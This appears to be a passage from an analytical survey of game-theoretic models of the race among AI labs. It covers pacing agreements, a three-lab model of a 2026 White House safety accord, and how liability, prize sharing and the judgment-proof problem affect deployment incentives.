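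Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. At or above the upper one, pacing can hold at every lag, since a firm on the threshold would rather pace even against a rival it cannot see. In between, it holds only up to a maximum lag. For the parameters above and a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
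|---|---|
| 5% | No lag at all |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |

At a hazard of 6%, an agreement that would hold between two labs that hid nothing would fail if each kept new models secret for a year. The numbers of years depend on the choice of a ten-year unit, but how steeply they change across the table does not. Just above the lower cutoff, pacing is barely better than racing, so even a small hidden lead is enough to break the agreement.

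Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag because they would see models before release. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, as a possible evaluator. So does Amodei, who relies on evaluators to make any pacing commitment verifiable. The formal model may understate the need for evaluators because it treats an undeployed system as harmless. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, worry about AI that automates research, which a lab could use internally long before release.

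Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but public knowledge of capabilities often raised the risk in the 2016 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The results differ because teams can do different things with the knowledge. Teams in the 2016 model choose their safety level once, so a team that learns of a close rival can cut precautions but cannot respond to what that rival did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a jump in a rival's capability is evidence that it broke the agreement, and disclosure deters cheating only because the other firm still has time to respond.

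An evaluator might be able to deter violations without provoking the other firm by confirming that a firm has kept to the agreed pace while keeping the firm's capabilities confidential. Such a report should be enough to sustain pacing between two firms that start level. If one firm is ahead, it must also know how far ahead it is to decide when to wait.

### When shared risk changes the game

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar split between racing and restraint with a much simpler model. Two countries simultaneously make a single choice between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to reach artificial general intelligence receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe reduces both countries' payoffs.

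Against a rival on the baseline, accelerating adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected prize. If that exceeds the shared cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, neither country wants to accelerate first, and the game becomes a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. For illustration, let *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, which makes the expected gain from accelerating 16. One country's payoffs are then:

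| What happens | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay on the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |

With a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone beats restraint by 6. With a cost of 25, it loses by 9.

The condition is easier to meet when the game is repeated. Suppose each round brings artificial general intelligence with some fixed probability, leaving aside any profits before then. A country that accelerates against a grim trigger gains 6 if the technology arrives in that round. Otherwise, both countries accelerate from then on, and the cheat's expected payoff is 50 instead of 60. With a shared cost of 10, restraint survives if the chance of arrival in each round is below 62.5%. Countries that would keep an agreement on a longer timeline can therefore break it if they believe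 the finish is very near.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the one-shot argument to superintelligence. If losing control of it would be nine times as bad as winning is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of losing control passes 10%. That threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race to a rival, because a player deciding whether to cheat on a pausing rival is not at risk of losing. Fear of losing matters when a player doubts that the rival is pausing, which is why the essay calls verification and assurance the hard part.

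These models differ on whether enough danger can rule out racing. In Abraham and colleagues' model it never can, because one accelerating country brings the whole shared loss on both, so a country whose rival accelerates can't reduce that loss by holding back. They list this as an assumption worth changing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the hazard, so a high enough hazard makes slowing worthwhile on its own. In the numerical race, a firm's precaution lowers the risk by the same amount whatever its rival does, and a larger loss from disaster makes both firms more careful but never creates a second equilibrium.

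### How far the results carry over

Where racing and pacing are both equilibria, public statements may help firms reach the better one, even though nobody enforces them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. Such knowledge can help in a coordination game, where each side lacks confidence that its rival will hold back, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to cheat anyway. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin nonetheless thought that the labs' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

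*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a front-runner and a laggard that can each race or pause. Besides outcomes like those above, the model has one called subversion, in which the front-runner pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard uses the pause to overtake it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model a laggard also races, but only to catch up, after which both firms pace.

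The assumption that safety progresses at a fixed speed is harder to defend. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. If that is right, *g* depends partly on capability. It also depends on spending, and both firms share one threshold. In the illustration, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the value of pacing from 0.400 to 0.417 for each firm, including a firm that paid nothing towards it. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to pay, and a pacing agreement that covers only speed would not change that incentive.

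Leaving out harm to outsiders matters most at low hazards. At a constant hazard of 4% a year, racing is worth 0.417 to the firms in the illustration and pacing is worth 0.400. If a disaster also cost outsiders more than one year of the two firms' combined profits at the time, total welfare would be higher under pacing, leaving aside what customers gain from faster progress. A catastrophe could easily cost that much. Yet neither firm would want to pace, and a perfectly transparent agreement would not change that. The same gap between the firms' interests and total welfare separates 0.48 from 0.88 in the numerical race.

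Finally, the model has only two firms. The hazard depends on the most capable system anywhere, so a third firm racing outside the agreement could eventually bring back all of the danger, even if the other two complied.

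## The White House Accord of September 2026 in a three-lab model

President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, seventeen days after the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace. The accord covers how labs check their models but not how fast they build them. In November, Gan used a model of three racing labs to ask whether such an accord would slow the labs down.

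### What the companies signed

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits in the two-page document:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that their models do not break into computer systems.
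2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and leaves legislation for later. Gan quotes its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, listed pressing ahead among the accord's terms. Two weeks after the signing, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step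 towards self-regulation but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The accord includes outside evaluators, though they may not have the access Amodei wanted, and it leaves out the shared limits on pace that he proposed.

### From research share to catastrophe

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab does. The lab chooses a research share *x*, the fraction of its compute used to develop stronger models, and keeps it fixed for the whole period. Safety research gets 5% of the compute, and the rest is used to serve customers.

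The research share determines when a lab arrives at the end of the period. Progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. More capable models also speed up research, by a factor of ten over the whole period. Gan assumes that a lab with a research share of 50% takes 18 months. At any other share, the number of months is

*T*(*x*) = 12 log₂[1 + 1.83√(0.5/*x*)].

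Halving research's share of the lab's compute to 25% delays arrival only to 22.1 months, because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each level of capability. Even with a share of 0.06%, arrival comes at 69 months. The lab's compute grows about 2,900-fold in that time, so by the end its research uses about 1.7 times as much compute as the whole lab had at the start.

Danger comes both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's numbers, each extra year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. Delay lets a lab reach each level with more safety knowledge, but it also keeps the lab at each level for longer.

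The cumulative hazard *H*(*x*) is the total danger over the whole period. If all labs use the same share, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). Gan sets this probability at 75% for a race at full speed, which makes *H* about 1.39. Each of the three labs contributes a third of the hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stood to gain.

If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize. Lab *i* wins it with probability

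*p*ᵢ = exp(−*κT*ᵢ)/[exp(−*κT*₁) + exp(−*κT*₂) + exp(−*κT*₃)],

where *κ* measures how much a head start matters. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075 per month. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two equal rivals then wins with a probability of 55%, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

A lab's expected payoff is the chance of no catastrophe, times a discount for the wait, times (*B* + Π*p*ᵢ), where *B* is what the lab is worth without the prize and Π is the prize. Gan sets Π at three times *B* and the discount rate *r* at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.

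### The value of a month, and three hurdles

The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which cumulative hazard, *H*, falls if all labs do a little less research and arrive one month later. At a research share of 50%, *V* is 8.3% a month, so *H* falls by 0.083 for each month of delay. The extra safety knowledge lowers *H* by about 0.108, while the longer exposure raises it by about 0.026. The first month would therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Each additional month is worth less as labs slow down further.

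A hurdle is the lowest *V* at which a lab, or the labs together, will accept another month of delay. Suppose first that a common rule sets one research share for every lab so as to maximise their joint payoff. A month of delay costs them *r* in discounting, and the prize goes to one of them whatever the pace. They accept the month if

*V* ≥ *r* = 0.25%.

Now let *N* labs choose separately, but suppose that speed has no effect on who wins. A lab that slows down alone by a month still pays *r*, but it reduces the industry's hazard by only *V*/*N*. It accepts the month if

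*V* ≥ *Nr* = 0.75%.

If speed does affect who wins, the lab also gives up some of its chance of the prize. Starting level with its rivals, it loses *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*² of that chance per month of delay, which is 1.67 percentage points for three labs. To express this as a fraction of the lab's payoff, multiply by Π and divide by Π/*N* + *B*. The result is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In Gan's numbers *π* is one half, so the loss is 2.5% of the payoff. The lab accepts the month if *V*/*N* is at least *r* plus this loss. Multiplying by *N* gives

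*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%,

which Gan rounds to 8.3%. This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

Labs slow down until *V* falls to their hurdle. The table adds a case in which each lab counts all the hazard from its own research, as if it had to compensate its rivals for their losses, but still competes for the prize:

| Regime | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
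|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, each lab counting all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate choices, speed not affecting the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing labs would settle on a research share of 50%. These are scenario values, not estimates of what any lab will do or how dangerous AI is. The model then calculates how far labs would slow down from that starting point under other arrangements.

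The results are sensitive to *κ*, which sets how much a head start matters. If a head start mattered half as much, racing labs would devote 8% of their compute to research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would devote all of the 95% left after safety research, and the chance would be 81%. The results also depend on the length of the takeoff. Gan's method of choosing *κ* fails for full-speed takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, but the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. If *κ* stays at 0.075 and a full-speed takeoff would take 9 months, racing labs again use all 95%, and the chance of catastrophe is 77%.

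Adding labs makes each one race harder. Going from two labs to four raises the hurdle from 5.0% to 10.6% and the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, individual labs may slow down, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

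A much milder common rule has much less effect. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7%. The takeoff then lasts 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

### How much the prize explains

In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The rule corrects for the prize motive and the harm to rivals, and Gan removes each in turn to calculate its contribution.

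Removing the prize motive first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap and leaves 9% to be explained by the harm to rivals. In the opposite order, making each lab count all the hazard it adds lowers the chance from 75% to 33%, and removing the prize motive then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize motive explains 65% of the gap.

The order matters because the two distortions multiply, as they did in the general formula for a racing firm's precaution. The prize motive alone supports a research share of 3.1% and the harm to rivals alone supports 0.33%, but together they produce a share of 50%.

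In this model, dividing the prize equally among the labs would have the same effect as removing the prize motive. It would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12% without any limit on speed. Sharing the prize did less in the numerical race, where it closed only 45% of the gap to the firms' joint optimum.

Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
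|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap the prize explains, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap the prize explains, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the lower-risk case, labs need less incentive to race. Gan's equations imply that a year's head start would have to raise a lab's odds against a rival by only about 12% to produce a research share of 50%, whereas in the main case it multiplies them by about 2.5. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the harm to rivals are enough to push labs past 50% even without the contest.

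Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were between 5% and 10%, and points out that a probability that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher. But if someone's estimate is below 11.8% even on that assumption, this model doesn't support the claim that the prize drives the race. A common rule would still slow the labs somewhat. Even at a 5% chance of catastrophe, a month of delay at a research share of 50% is worth 0.31%, slightly above the common hurdle of 0.25%.

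### One lab's restraint

Suppose one lab cuts its research share to 0.06% on its own. Its two rivals respond by slowing from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that all three would achieve under a common rule at the same share. Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction of a smaller gain:

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe | If the same share bound all three | Part of the common rule's gain |
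|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one of three level labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is more than three times *B* and speed up if it is less. With Gan's numbers, the prize is exactly three times *B*, so the others don't respond to a slight slowdown.

The lab that slows to 0.06% sees its chance of winning the prize fall from 33% to about 1%, which outweighs its better odds of survival. Gan's payoff formula implies that this lab would lose about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's would more than double. Under a common rule, each of the three labs would have an expected payoff about 3.3 times as high as in the race.

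Each lab would still gain by breaking the rule. If one lab raises its research share from 0.06% to 7.7% while the other two stay where they are, it arrives 39 months before them and has a 90% chance of winning the prize. The chance of catastrophe rises from 6% to 22%, but that lab's expected payoff rises by about 70%, while each of the others loses roughly half of theirs. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold.

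A common speed rule among rivals also raises competition-law questions. Four consumers have already sued AI companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. AI companies have sought an antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already permits enough safety cooperation.

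### If labs published everything

Gan finds one way to reach the coordinated pace without a speed limit. If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, which Gan calls open source in its ideal form, all three work from a single shared frontier, and the pace depends on their average research share.

If one of the three labs raises its research share, the average rises by a third as much. All the labs arrive earlier together, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The lab saves a third of the time it would have saved on a frontier of its own, and the shared hazard rises by a third of what it would if all three had raised their shares. The thirds cancel, so the lab compares *V* with *r*, the same comparison as under a common rule. The average research share falls to 0.06%. Removing only the contest would leave it at 0.33%, because each lab would still ignore most of the harm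 to its rivals.

Real releases fall short of this in several ways. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start for as long as it waits. With *κ* at 0.075, a six-month delay would raise its odds against a rival by more than half. Labs also keep some research private, which gives them a separate reason to speed up. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Gan treats catastrophe as misalignment, so the model also omits the harm from misuse by criminals or hostile states who read the findings. In a real decision about whether to publish frontier research, that harm could easily matter more than anything the model includes.

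### The accord and the race

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because it leaves the racing hurdle unchanged. For each month it saves, a lab that has passed every audit still improves its odds of winning by the same amount, worth 2.5% of its payoff, and still bears only a third of the hazard its speed adds. Labs therefore keep their research share at 50% and arrive in 18 months. Making the four layers compulsory by law would not change this calculation.

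The accord could still make the race safer. If audits led labs to devote more compute to safety, or made safety research more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall, though in Gan's calculations labs respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the gain. Audits could also slow development in a way the model does not represent, because the accord calls on companies to fix the problems their auditors find, and repairs take time. If every lab had to stop for months for repairs, the audits would act partly as a common rule. But nothing in the accord requires a lab to stop, and a lab that stopped alone would fall behind the others.

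Gan does not model the auditing, so the results do not show how many dangerous faults an auditor would catch. The accord does not require companies to publish the audit findings, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how many faults the auditors catch.

The common rule maximises only the labs' own payoff, so 69 months is not the efficient length of the takeoff. The rule leaves out outsiders' losses, which would favour an even slower takeoff, and customers' gains from better AI, which would favour a faster one.

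The model's most restrictive assumption is probably that each lab picks one research share and keeps it. In a full-speed takeoff, three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which labs cross in the last three months. A lab that could change its speed might move quickly through the safer first half and slow down for the second, adding far fewer than 51 months. Labs in this model also can't respond when a rival speeds up, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's finding that a pledge on speed would collapse therefore applies to labs that can't observe and respond to one another.

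## Strict liability in a race to deploy first

In Gan's model, danger builds up for as long as labs develop AI, whereas Tan concentrates it in a single event, the first deployment of artificial general intelligence. Tan asks how valuable the technology must become before one of two rivals deploys it. Tan has the United States and China in mind, though the same payoffs can describe two firms. In both the first version of the paper (December 2025) and the revision (May 2026), Tan argues that a catastrophe that would ruin both rivals deters neither, however large, and that liability could restore the deterrent.

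### Leading and following

Whichever rival deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* its system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and is worth *V*. The follower then gets a share *S* of that value and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − *π* the system is misaligned, and each rival loses *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

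- leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

While *V* is low, each rival would rather follow than pay *I*. Once leading becomes the better position, each rushes to deploy before the other does. The switch comes where the two payoffs are equal. Both contain the term −(1 − *π*)*D*, so it cancels, which leaves

*V* = *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

This is the deployment threshold, and it does not depend on *D*. A competitor that lets its rival go first faces the same disaster with the same probability, so a larger *D* gives it no reason to hold back.

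The method comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, which showed that when either of two firms can move first, the threat of preemption leaves the leader no better off than the follower. In an ordinary market, that competition uses up the leader's extra profit, but in Tan's race it can leave both rivals with negative payoffs.

To see when, find the value at which the leader's own payoff is zero:

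*V* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*].

Let *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8, *S* = 0 and *D* = 100. The deployment threshold is *V* = 12.5, but the leader breaks even only at *V* = 37.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because rivals deploy there at an expected loss. At *V* = 25, for example, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. If *D* were 1,000, the leader's break-even value would rise to 262.5, but the deployment threshold would still be 12.5. Tan therefore concludes that a greater danger widens the region without delaying deployment.

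In the full model, *V* fluctuates randomly and *π* rises with the time spent on safety research. These changes don't affect the thresholds, which are calculated from payoffs at a single moment. The model therefore leaves out the tradeoff between deploying now and deploying a safer system later.

### How much liability the leader must face

Tan next makes the leader pay an additional amount *P* if its system is misaligned. The follower's payoff does not change. The deployment threshold becomes

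*V* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*]/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

In the example, liability of 100 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5 and eliminates the region. If the leader could pay only 25, the threshold would rise to 18.75, and three quarters of the region would remain.

The critical level of liability went wrong in the December draft. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, gives it as *S*[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/(1 − *S*), which is zero when *S* = 0. Zero liability cannot close a region that runs from 12.5 to 37.5. Setting the draft's own two thresholds equal gives instead

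*P* = [(1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)*D* − *SI*]/[(1 − *S*)(1 − *π*)].

At *S* = 0 this equals *D*, or 100. The printed formula also reverses the effect of sharing. If the follower gets 20% of the value, the liability needed falls to 62.5, but the printed formula's result rises from 0 to 7.5.

The revision corrects the algebra and also changes the benchmark. The draft asked when deployment would break even for the leader, leaving the liability payment aside. The revised paper asks when it would break even for both rivals together, which happens at

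*V* = [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*]/*π* = 62.5.

With *S* = 0, liability must be 2*D*, or 200, to raise the deployment threshold that far. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

The doubling is needed because the leader expects to suffer its own loss of *D* whoever deploys, so that loss has no effect on its decision. Liability therefore has to cover both the leader's own loss and the *D* it inflicts on its rival.

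The effect of liability also depends on who receives the money. Tan leaves the follower's payoff unchanged, so *P* is in effect a fine paid to a third party. Under ordinary strict liability, the leader would compensate the follower. A fully compensated follower loses nothing in a disaster, so with *S* = 0 its payoff is zero, and the leader deploys only if its own payoff after paying damages is above zero. Damages of 100 are then enough to raise the threshold to 62.5. Like a fine, damages make leading less attractive, but they also make following safer.

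Harm to outsiders raises both the damages and the equivalent fine. If a disaster also cost outsiders 250, deployment would break even for everyone at 125. Full damages would be 350, and an equivalent fine would be 450.

None of this yields efficient precaution, because the rivals deploy as soon as deployment stops being a loss for the pair, even if waiting would bring them a larger combined gain. At *V* = 62.5 and *π* = 0.8, with no harm to outsiders, their combined expected gain is exactly zero. If they waited until *π* reached 0.9, with *V* unchanged, the gain would be 26.25 before discounting for the delay. Tan assumes *π* = 1 − exp(−*λτ*), where *τ* is time spent on safety research and *λ* is the speed of learning. On that curve, reaching 90% takes 43% longer than reaching 80%, so waiting would often be worthwhile. A fine of 200 doesn't make either rival wait, and holding both back until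 90% would take a fine of about 463. The prize still motivates them to deploy first, as it did in the numerical race under liability for all harm.

A court can't collect anything after human extinction, so the revised paper proposes that the leader post collateral before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. This does not match Tan's equation, in which the leader pays only if its system is misaligned. A certain loss of 40 deters uncertified deployment as much as a 20% chance of losing 200, so the collateral could be a fifth of the size. Tan concedes that no firm or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and a fifth of that would be no more realistic, but the reduction could matter a good deal for smaller disasters. A certified leader would forfeit nothing, however, so the result would depend on how high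 a *π* the certifier demanded, which makes the scheme closer to a safety floor than to liability.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to raise *S*. A larger share for the follower makes leading less urgent, and no one has to pay damages after a disaster. With the same numbers and no liability, the thresholds are:

| Follower's share | Deployment threshold | Leader's break-even value |
|---|---|---|
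| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 53.6 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 45% | 125 | 68.2 |

The region closes at

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D*/[*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*],

which is 40% here. Both rivals then break even at the deployment threshold, and so does the pair, so the choice of benchmark no longer matters. Under the double liability rule, by contrast, the leader would still expect to lose 20 at the threshold once it counted the fine. The remedies can also substitute for each other. If the follower gets 20%, a fine of 100 does the work of 200.

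The threshold rises steeply as the share approaches one half. At exactly half, leading is never better than following, because only the leader pays *I*. A share that is slightly too large can therefore hold back a useful system. With a 45% share and *V* = 100, deployment has an expected value of 30 for the pair, 14 for the leader and 16 for the follower, so each would rather the other went first. Tan defends erring in this direction because the world can recover from a delay but not from ruin. Harm to outsiders strengthens that case. If a disaster would also do 250 of harm to outsiders, a 45% share is exactly right, because everyone together breaks even at *V* = 125, which is the threshold that share sets.

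In Fudenberg and Tirole's abstract model, too, firms can both wait for the late adoption date that suits them best when there is little to gain from moving first. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a treaty under which the winner gives up part of its gains, but this would be hard to enforce. Tan's model sets *S* near zero because Tan expects the winner to dominate its rival militarily and economically, and it is hard to see who would make such a winner share. The clause is more plausible between companies under one government, which could tax the winner even if that company no longer wanted to cooperate.

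### Whether a smaller disaster would slow the race

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot," would not slow the race by itself, although some people expect one to frighten developers into cooperating. Tan's examples include a trading agent that sets off a market crash and a power-management system that cuts electricity to hospitals. Such a disaster might raise both rivals' estimates of *D*, but *D* cancels out. It would help only if it led governments to impose liability or prize sharing.

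That argument covers only how a disaster changes estimates of *D*. A serious accident should also lower estimates of *π*, and *π* does not cancel. If both rivals revised *π* from 0.8 to 0.5, the deployment threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. They would wait a little longer, but not nearly long enough, because the value at which the pair breaks even would rise from 62.5 to 220.

Distrust can make the effect perverse. Suppose each rival thinks its own system is more likely to be aligned than the other's. Its deployment threshold, with *S* = 0, is then

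*V* = [*I* − *D*(*π*ₛ − *π*ᵣ)]/*π*ₛ,

where *π*ₛ is its estimate for its own system and *π*ᵣ its estimate for the rival's. Now *D* matters, but it speeds deployment up. With estimates of 80% and 70%, the threshold falls from 12.5 to zero, so each rival would deploy a system with no commercial value just to stop the other from deploying first. A fine of 50 would do no more than bring the threshold back to 12.5. Tan cites the leaders of several AI companies who have justified racing on the grounds that they would be safer winners.

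### What the cancellation depends on

The leader's and follower's payoffs leave out a third possibility, that nobody deploys. Suppose the rivals make a single simultaneous choice at *V* = 25, and that if both deploy, each has an even chance of being the leader. If neither deploys, both get zero. One rival's payoffs are:

| Its choice | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −20 |
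| Deploy | −10 | −15 |

Throughout the suicide region, deploying is better only if the other rival also deploys, so mutual waiting is also an equilibrium of this one-off game. A larger *D* extends that equilibrium to higher values of *V*. The shared loss deters a rival that expects the other to wait, but not one that expects to be beaten. Abraham and colleagues find the same dependence on expectations in their coordination game, as does the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* when the danger is high. When *V* is between 37.5 and 62.5, the incentives are worse, because each rival gains by deploying whatever the other does, even though the pair loses.

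Tan's result still holds if both rivals are sure that *V* will eventually pass 37.5. Just below that value, a rival that waits is likely to end up as the follower and lose 20, but it would lose almost nothing by deploying at once, so it deploys. Knowing this, the other would deploy slightly earlier, and the same reasoning repeats at each lower value down to 12.5. The belief that somebody will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway removes the deterrent, because one rival's restraint would then not improve safety.

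Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same point. A state that refrains from a first strike can avoid a nuclear war, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain. By contrast, the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, written for general readers, says the risk in the AI race becomes "a fixed condition of the game".

One firm's decision to stop can matter even when it removes none of the danger by itself. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where further progress, with its rival standing still, would add less to a firm's profits, in percentage terms, than to its risk of losing them. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and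 stop too. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. In a version of the model where firms can doubt that their rival would ever stop, it is the only equilibrium if each thinks the other is likely to be a type that never stops and stopping is observed only with a delay.

Shared risk restrains firms more directly in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where a leader that pauses lowers the hazard, and in Gan's model, where each lab contributes part of the hazard. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that if a misaligned system could cause catastrophe even if its developer lost the race, pausing might become the best choice whatever the rival did.

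Tan's assumption therefore fits a secret sprint near the finish, when either side could deploy within weeks, neither can see the other's decision in time to respond, and the first deployment decides the outcome. It is a poor fit for the earlier years of development, when labs release a series of models, watch one another's releases and add to the danger separately. Tan allows for part of this difference, since reliable evidence that a rival is far from being able to deploy lets the leader wait, though evidence that the rival is close could set off a sprint.

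The effect of a fine, unlike that of full compensation, also depends on what each rival expects the other to do. A fine of 200 produces a threshold of 62.5 only if each expects the other to deploy. A rival that expects the other to wait also counts its own loss, so its threshold under the same fine is 87.5. Full compensation gives 62.5 in both cases, because a compensated follower gets zero, just as it would if nobody deployed. Each rival can therefore ignore what the other will do, provided it believes the other could pay.

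## Damages larger than a firm can pay

Damages deter a firm only up to the amount it can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000.

As a result, the injurer takes too little care and may also take up an activity it should have avoided. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, then spends too little on its safety.

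### The cap in the numerical race

In the numerical race, a disaster costs the firm responsible 150 and everyone else 400. Each additional 100 that a court could collect from that firm, up to 400, raises its precaution by 0.16:

| Collectible damages | Precaution | Chance of disaster | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 19.4% | −6.6 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 16.8% | 5.6 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 14.2% | 15.2 |
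| 400 | 0.68 | 9.1% | 26.7 |

If the disaster would also destroy the firm or the courts, no damages can be collected, and firms behave as they would without liability. Once damages exceed what a firm can pay, greater harm to the public doesn't lead it to take more precaution. If the harm to outsiders were 2,500 instead of 250, the efficient level of precaution would rise to its maximum of 1, but a firm that could pay only 100 would still choose 0.20.

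Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because an injurer who takes due care owes nothing. Suppose a court sets due care at the efficient level of 0.88. A firm that could pay about 212 would comply, because complying would cost less than the damages it would otherwise expect to pay. Under strict liability, it would choose only 0.38. Negligence can even overcome the prize motive. A firm able to pay 400 would choose 0.88 under negligence, compared with 0.68 under strict liability. A firm that could pay only 100 would ignore the standard and choose 0.20, as it would under strict liability.

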